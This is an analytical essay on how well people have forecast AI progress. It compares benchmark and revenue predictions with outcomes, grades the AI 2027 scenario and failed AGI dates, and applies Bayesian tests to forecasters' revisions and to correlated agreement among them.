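Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, at least on the questions that already have answers. None of those questions is about AGI. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2030 ends, so anyone scoring forecasters now has to use questions that resolve sooner, such as those about benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

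### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own expectations and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks that someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

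Todd made formal forecasts after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel in August 2025. The table compares some of them with other people's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
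| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading developers | $100 billion by July 2026 |

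By his own count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. Only his revenue forecast may turn out to have been too optimistic.

He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low benchmark scores. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and a model at 4% is only three doublings away from 32%.

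Todd is assessing his own forecasts, and the result favours his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His clearest examples also come from maths and coding, where benchmark scores have risen quickly. Still, he reports his own misses prominently, and FRI's results support the same conclusion. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

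### FRI's panel and its 2022 tournament

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

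An error of about five years sounds enormous, but a reader of the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' 14% amounts to two, so they were wrong by three problems. (Todd's figure of 53% would be eight.)

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

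The experts' answer implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. With the more recent doubling time of four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction. So the panel seems to have extrapolated an out-of-date trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament tests forecasts over a longer period. By September 2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The next table, based on FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

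| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, though they surprised the superforecasters more. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the results are independent evidence. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four happened for one reason, that language models improved faster than people expected, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The lower figure is nearer the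 truth, because a model that is much better at one of these tests is usually better at the others.

The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect more from their own technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in energy.

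Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### What AI researchers expected, task by task

AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 when AI will be able to do individual tasks, and their early answers held up well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the first survey's 32 milestones with what AI could do in early 2023, when it could write school essays but not fold laundry, and judged the 352 respondents' overall forecast "just right".

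Researchers' later forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they changed the date to 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it by then and could certainly do it by 2024.

The biggest miss may be in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such a result, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Mathematicians haven't yet validated the solution, which could take years, but Todd says AI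 had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The same survey's median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, twelve years before its date for the maths problem. These dates suggest that the researchers did not have one consistent view of the future, though they aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine could outperform every mathematician and still need years to solve the hardest problems.

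### People who already expected fast progress

Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers and followers to predict that year's results. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question | Level when they answered | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
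|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
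| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The levels in the first and fifth rows and for SWE-bench include scores for o3. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people answered without knowing those scores.

The Cybench forecast was too low partly because people judged the tasks to be hard instead of extending the trend. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast started from $4.7 billion, which was outdated because it included OpenAI's sales from August 2024. But revenue grew 4.8 times, while many respondents assumed it would grow two to three times, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion.

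Three members of the AI Futures Project did well. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. It lists only staff who agreed to share their names, so it may leave out weaker results. The AI Digest ran a new survey in January 2026 that added questions on how much AI speeds up work, but nobody can score it until the year ends.

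### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by estimating how fast real progress is moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the increase happened at about one-third of the predicted pace.

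In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication, and at 65% of the pace, 21 months of progress would take about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65). This moves the start of the transition to the end of 2027, and the same calculation moves its end to mid-2029. Because the project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it settled on mid-2028 to mid-2030.

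The 65% depends heavily on choices the graders made. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. Without that step, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The baseline matters too, since time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model but only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

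The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. After writing the scenario, the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Many of the qualitative predictions were also correct, though some were easy. The project acknowledges that its description of how companies train models was already true at publication. Other predictions were riskier. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the project estimated the real lead at no more than two months. Lifland told AXRP that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that working through specific possibilities was valuable.

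In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of that increase may come from dropping its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, which was far off. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the team thought AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

A single figure for the pace of progress hides large differences between measures. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But a forecast curve that keeps getting steeper can match the data for a year and then pull far ahead of it. The typical model run that looked on schedule in early 2026 reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, while Naam's conversion from benchmark scores put OpenAI's agents at only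 about nine hours this autumn, nearly four doublings short.

### AGI dates that have already failed

Elon Musk made some of the clearest failed predictions. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in April 2024 he said AGI might arrive within two years. Both deadlines have passed, and no broad expert group accepts that AI has reached those levels.

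Other early claims can soon be checked. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction, but said a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. It put the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%, an estimate that predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

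*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes its grading easier to dispute than most.

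A forecast hasn't necessarily failed when its date passes. Shane Legg's most likely year for AGI, 2025, has gone by, but he always gave later years a large chance, whereas Musk gave no such probabilities.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from when it was made. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

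Sceptics can fairly use that record against any confident date. But the "15 to 25 years" pattern now fits the broad surveys better than it fits the early forecasters. AI Impacts' median was about 17 years away when researchers answered, and the medians on FRI's 2026 panel were 21 years away for superforecasters and 24 for experts. Dates of 2028 to 2030 are only two to four years away, so the people who give them will soon find out whether they were wrong. (A group's median can land 20 years away without many members choosing that answer, so the match doesn't show that the panels are repeating the old habit.)

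A list of failed AGI dates also can't show whether forecasters lean early or late, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A 2015 forecast of AGI in 2060, for example, can't fail before 2060 unless AGI arrives sooner. Benchmark questions are a fairer test because forecasters can be wrong in both directions, and on those questions they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

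### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI dates?

The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. According to AI Futures Project, this would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030.

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better. An observer therefore couldn't use forecasters' records on benchmarks to decide which group to believe. Forecasters who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

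FRI's researchers hoped that short-range accuracy in their tournament would show whose long-range views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of existential risk. This finding isn't a direct test of AGI date forecasts, and most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, it weakens the idea that good short-range forecasters can be relied on to agree about the distant future.

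Forecasters' errors about recent AI progress are a stronger reason to doubt their AGI dates than their successes are to trust them. If someone expects AGI in 2050 because they think capabilities will grow slowly, and capabilities keep growing faster than they predicted, one of their reasons was wrong. This partly applies to FRI's experts, because they underestimated time horizons in the same survey in which they gave their AGI dates. It doesn't apply to Erdil, because rapid benchmark progress doesn't contradict his reasons.

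Forecasting models allow a more specific check, because they calculate the AGI date from inputs that observers can score long before then. A measured error in an input therefore bears on the date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that estimated when developers could afford enough computation for transformative AI. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she came close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about four times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient. The retrospective's writer thinks that this error, with some smaller ones in the same direction, was enough to throw off the whole estimate.

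Forecasters' errors have been less consistent on real-world effects than on benchmarks. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, academic publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The researcher warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue in 2025, although they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch thinks the revenue figures may be an exception.

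Longer scenarios test more of the chain from capabilities to consequences. Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026 is the best-known success, though the praise for it in Astral Codex Ten comes from his co-author on *AI 2027*. Two of the errors listed in that article were events that happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. The story is also only one person's forecast, and observers began to pay attention to it because it had proved largely accurate.

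The tournament's next large set of questions settles in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists.

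## Are the revisions as large as the evidence warrants?

Forecasters can be right to change their dates and still change them by too much or too little. How far they should change them depends on how much more likely the new evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Probability theory expresses that comparison as a number, and also provides some ways to check a whole series of revisions without knowing anything about AI.

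### How far should METR's report move a forecast?

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A forecaster converts the old probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before METR's report a forecaster gave a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. Suppose also that a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is six times as likely if SAR will arrive by then as if it will not. After learning of a doubling, the forecaster should have odds of 6 to 3, or a 67% chance.

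These invented figures show where a ratio of 6 might come from.

| When SAR arrives | Chance before | Chance of a doubling by autumn 2026 | Chance after learning of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 60% | 67% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 50% | 5% | 11% |

The last two rows together give a 10% chance of a doubling if SAR doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, and 60% is six times that. The doubling nearly rules out the late dates, but it does much less to distinguish an arrival in 2027 from one in 2028 or 2029, because AI would probably be speeding up research in the latter cases too.

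This calculation assumes the doubling happened, but METR could have misread noisy data. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't. The ratio then falls from 6 to 4, and the forecaster should go up only to 57%. If the false-positive rate were 23% instead of 5%, the ratio would be only 2 and the forecast should be 40%. An outsider who can't see the redacted evidence has to guess that rate, and moderate differences in the guess change the forecast a lot.

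A forecaster who starts at 25% needs stronger beliefs to go beyond 67%, with a ratio of 12 to reach 80% and 27 to reach 90%. With the 60% in the table, a ratio of 27 implies only about a 2% chance of a doubling if SAR arrives after 2027, which is hard to defend because the later dates include early 2028. A forecaster who starts at 40% can justify 80% more easily, because that requires a ratio of only 6.

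Eli Lifland's revision implies a similar ratio. In August he gave the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone than SAR, a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Linear interpolation gives about 18% by the end of 2027, and his chance of SAR by then was presumably lower. In November Lifland and colleagues all called SAR in 2027 likely, so he must have put it above 50%. Moving from about 18% or less to above 50% takes a ratio of at least 4.6 for everything he learned in between, and METR's report was the largest part of that.

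The speed-up was also far larger than the team's model had predicted, but a result can be surprising whichever AGI date is right. It can also mean that the model is wrong. To use invented numbers again, someone might be 80% confident in a model that gives a result a 4% chance, and think the chance would be 20% if the model were wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only 44% confident in the model, so they have less reason to trust any new date it produces.

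### Why forecasters can't expect to move in a known direction

A forecaster who expects, on average, to forecast 40% next year should forecast 40% now. The forecaster in the table had a 22.5% chance of learning that progress had doubled and raising the forecast to 67%, and a 77.5% chance of learning that it hadn't and lowering the forecast to 13%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average 25%, which is where the forecaster began.

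A small fall was therefore much more likely than a rise, and a rational forecaster could have said so in advance. The rule only forbids expecting a change on average. It follows, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives SAR by 2027 a 25% probability should think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 50%.

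The rule supports a complaint Zvi made in November, when he asked people what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. Anyone who expected a large speed-up should have revised their forecast before METR published the report, and afterwards only to the extent that the report differed from what they expected.

Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. That isn't very rare, and a median date needn't be equally likely to move either way.

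Such a run may mean that the forecaster reacts too slowly, so that each revision covers only part of the distance. Cotra describes something like this. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and since the trend might have become faster, she raised her median to 24. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if horizons then doubled only every seven months, that would grow to more than 30 hours by December. (METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone was weak evidence.)

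*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people revised their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this habit might overreact to each new model and still be slow to accept a change in the trend.

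A series of revisions can also come from one mistaken belief that takes years to correct. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls that in 2018 OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people argued that progress would have to stop by then unless AGI came first. The actual doubling time was six to ten months. As better data came in, people who had relied on the wrong figure had reason to revise more than once in the same direction.

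Another commenter points out that even ideal forecasters can look predictable in hindsight while they are learning about something that changes slowly. Economists have debated whether this is true of financial markets, whose interest-rate forecasts seem to miss in the same direction for years. The pace of AI progress could easily be another case.

### Testing how much a forecast moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check for overreaction without knowing what the evidence was. It needs a series of probabilities p for one fixed event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster:

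expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Their example is the chance that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

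The proof uses the fact that when a probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so this surplus averages zero. A forecaster with a persistent surplus keeps moving back towards 50%, as happens when someone becomes confident on thin evidence and then has to become less confident.

Few AGI forecasters have published probabilities for the same event over time, but Ryan Greenblatt has done so for the full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029. His first two figures come from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The third comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), whose headline figure of 30% was for a slightly easier milestone.

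| When | Probability | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 25% | – | 0.188 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.010 | 0.128 |
| February–March 2026 | 26% | 0.012 | 0.192 |

Greenblatt revised his forecast twice, for a movement of 0.022. His uncertainty rose slightly, by 0.005, so his movement exceeded his reduction in uncertainty by 0.027.

That is far from proof of bias. The equation describes an average over everything that might have happened, and a rational person watching the two coins will show a surplus half the time. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single series that starts at 25% and runs until the answer is known must show movement of about 2.35 before an observer can reject rational updating with 95% confidence. To reach that threshold, Greenblatt would have to change his forecast by ten points about 235 times. Too little movement in a single series can't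 prove bias either, because some rational forecasters learn in tiny steps.

Some of his surplus may also be noise. He calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" and says his forecast moved somewhat later in a single week just because he thought more about it. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error in the reported probability adds twice its variance to the expected surplus from each change. An error with a standard deviation of five percentage points would account for 0.01 of his 0.027 surplus.

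The test works with more data. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange showed almost no excess movement once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using this version of the test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that would take about 136 series like Greenblatt's, from forecasters who weren't all reacting to the same models.

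Published dates alone can't show whether revisions are as large as the evidence warrants. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much it swings, could come from a rational person, unless an observer also knows how uncertain that person was at each step. A median alone is no more informative. Moving from 2027 to 2035 and back would be extraordinary for a forecaster who was sure to within a year, but ordinary for one whose distribution ran to 2100. The AI Futures Project applied the same principle informally to its own distributions. Asked whether another year of data should make its dates more certain, it replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow if the dates moved later.

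### Dates also move when nothing happens

A forecaster might think that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year and never learn anything except that it hasn't arrived yet.

| Start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Summer 2031 | 47% |
| 2026 | Summer 2032 | 41% |
| 2027 | Summer 2033 | 34% |
| 2028 | Summer 2034 | 27% |

The median moves a year later every year. This doesn't break the rule against predictable changes, because each year there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive and raise the probability to 100%. At the start of 2025, the probability had a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 41%, which averages to 47%.

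How fast a forecast's median moves later depends on how much probability the forecaster had put on the time that has passed. If a forecast gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by now and it hasn't, then without other news the new median is the old 60th percentile, because that date splits the remaining 80% in half.

A forecaster whose date stays the same may therefore have come to think AGI more likely in any given year. Kokotajlo's median was in 2029 both in 2021 and in April 2026. A forecaster who said 2029 in 2021 and assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI would have said about 2034 five years later. Keeping the date at 2029 would mean raising the yearly chance from about 8% to nearly 20%. Kokotajlo's views changed less than this if he had always thought AGI very unlikely before 2026, because the years that passed without AGI then ruled out little of his original forecast.

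Drift also makes the 2025 revisions look larger than they were. The Metaculus median for strong AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in the year to February 2026, and drift alone could explain up to one of those two years. It could also explain up to nine months of Kokotajlo's shift of about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. In 2026, forecasters who moved their dates earlier did so against the drift, so the change in their dates slightly understates the change in their views.

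Some people keep predicting the same waiting time rather than the same date. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* finds it suspicious that Dario Amodei said "2-3 years" twice, 20 months apart. A constant yearly chance of about 24% would justify the same forecast both times and leave a 63% chance of no AGI in the 20 months between, so one repetition is only weak evidence against the forecast. Many failed repetitions are stronger evidence. The same commenter compares Amodei with Elon Musk, who from 2015 to 2025 said nearly every year that self-driving was about a year away. If each of ten such claims had even a 50% chance of being right, the chance of all ten failing would be less than one in a thousand.

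### Overreaction, or mixed evidence?

The forecasters who went later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 may simply have followed the latest models. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so that their beliefs reflect the most recent signals and never settle down. The timing fits this pattern well. The dates moved later around the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and moved earlier after Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed them. In August 2025 a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one model, and suggested that GPT-5 might have been unimpressive only because OpenAI wanted something cheap to run. Seven months later, Greenblatt's probability had returned to its original level.

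Greenblatt wrote, in a piece published by Redwood Research, that GPT-5 hadn't caused most of the change in his forecast. Its release had only prompted him to write up the year so far. At the start of 2025 he had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August, but it hadn't. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than in 2024, but they would have to double every 96 days for AI to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028.

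His reasons in early 2026 were different. He wrote that Opus 4.5 alone wasn't much of a reason to revise his forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when it could easily test its own work. He estimated that time horizons on such tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected them to be four times as long. He weighed this against AI's poor judgement, which was improving much more slowly.

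His two revisions require only small likelihood ratios. Going from 25% to 15% requires evidence about 1.9 times as likely if full automation won't arrive by 2029 as if it will, and going back up to 26% requires evidence twice as likely if it will as if it won't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay shows how to calculate the maximum chance of such swings. A rational forecaster at 25% has at most an 88% chance of falling to 15%, and from there at most a 58% chance of rising to 26%, so the chance of the whole round trip can be as high as about 50%. Ten round trips between 20% and 30% would be a bad sign, because a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of making that many.

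Mixed evidence is therefore enough to explain Greenblatt's revisions, and probably most of the others up to the spring of 2026. In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts to later dates partly because they had found mistakes in their own model, and that part of the change was not an overreaction to a disappointing release.

The November revisions are larger and harder to judge. Zvi worried that some people were "overreacting" and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), he called a major revision "probably good and wise" for people whose earlier forecasts had underestimated the pace.

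A ratio of about 5, roughly what Lifland's move required, is defensible for someone who trusts METR's reading of the redacted evidence, but too high for someone who thinks METR could easily have mistaken a speed-up of 1.4x for a doubling. If the November forecasters overreacted, their probabilities for 2027 should tend to fall back over the coming months, even if the only bad news is that time has passed. Any forecaster who expects this fall should lower their probability now.

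## Does agreement among forecasters count as independent evidence?

A second forecaster who agrees with the first adds support for a date only if the two could have made different mistakes. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that the consistency of the recent shift towards earlier dates "across independent methods strengthens the signal". But if those methods (expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power) draw on the same data or the same few people, a single error could have moved all three.

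The same review cites "an independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But the assessment covered the same evidence as the review, and RAND published it.

### How much is each extra forecaster worth?

Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error. Averaging their dates is then as accurate as averaging the dates of this many independent forecasters:

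effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.6)). If each forecaster's date is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of 20 independent dates would typically be wrong by about 2.2 years, and the average of these 20 by about 7.9.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 1,580 forecasters |
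|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column uses the number of respondents in AI Impacts' newest survey. The effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts, no matter how many people take part. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 1,580 researchers count as fewer than ten independent ones. People who expect AGI late therefore can't settle the argument by counting how many forecasters agree with them either.

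Adding a like-minded forecaster to a group provides almost no independent evidence. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding a 21st forecaster raises the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.613 to 1.615. A forecaster whose errors were uncorrelated with the group's would raise it by 1, provided the average gave that person enough weight.

Nobody can measure ρ for AGI dates, because nobody will know the errors until AGI arrives. Close agreement doesn't reveal ρ, since the dates would cluster tightly whether they were all accurate or all shared one large error. Superforecasters, domain experts and AI researchers mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which suggests that different kinds of forecaster tend to make the same errors about AI and may do so on AGI dates too.

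### Counting shared evidence once

All forecasters should take METR's report on Anthropic into account, and we should expect their forecasts to mostly move the same way. But because they are responding to the same facts, it is a mistake to treat each revision as a new piece of evidence.

The invented forecaster from the previous section gave a 25% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. The forecaster then learned that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which was six times as likely if SAR would arrive by then than if it would not. This raised the forecast to 67%, or odds of 6 to 3. The forecaster might now hear that a colleague has read the same report and also raised their forecast. If the forecaster multiplies the odds by six again in response, they become 36 to 3, or 92%, although nobody has learned anything more about AI.

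The colleague's agreement is still some evidence, because a second reader might have found a flaw in the report, but it is much weaker evidence than a second report would be. If the colleague never read the report and is only repeating the forecaster's number, the agreement adds no evidence.

Most of the shift in RAND's review seems to come from shared evidence. AI improved faster than almost anyone expected in 2020, survey respondents and Metaculus users noticed, and modellers put the faster trends into their calculations. Sarma and colleagues report that newer trend data moves the central estimate of compute-based models from around 2040 to around 2030. The agreement makes it unlikely that the whole shift comes from a flaw in one method, such as the wording of a survey or the kind of person who joins Metaculus, but it does much less to support any particular year. The review accordingly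 rates robustness as high for the direction of the shift and low for specific dates.

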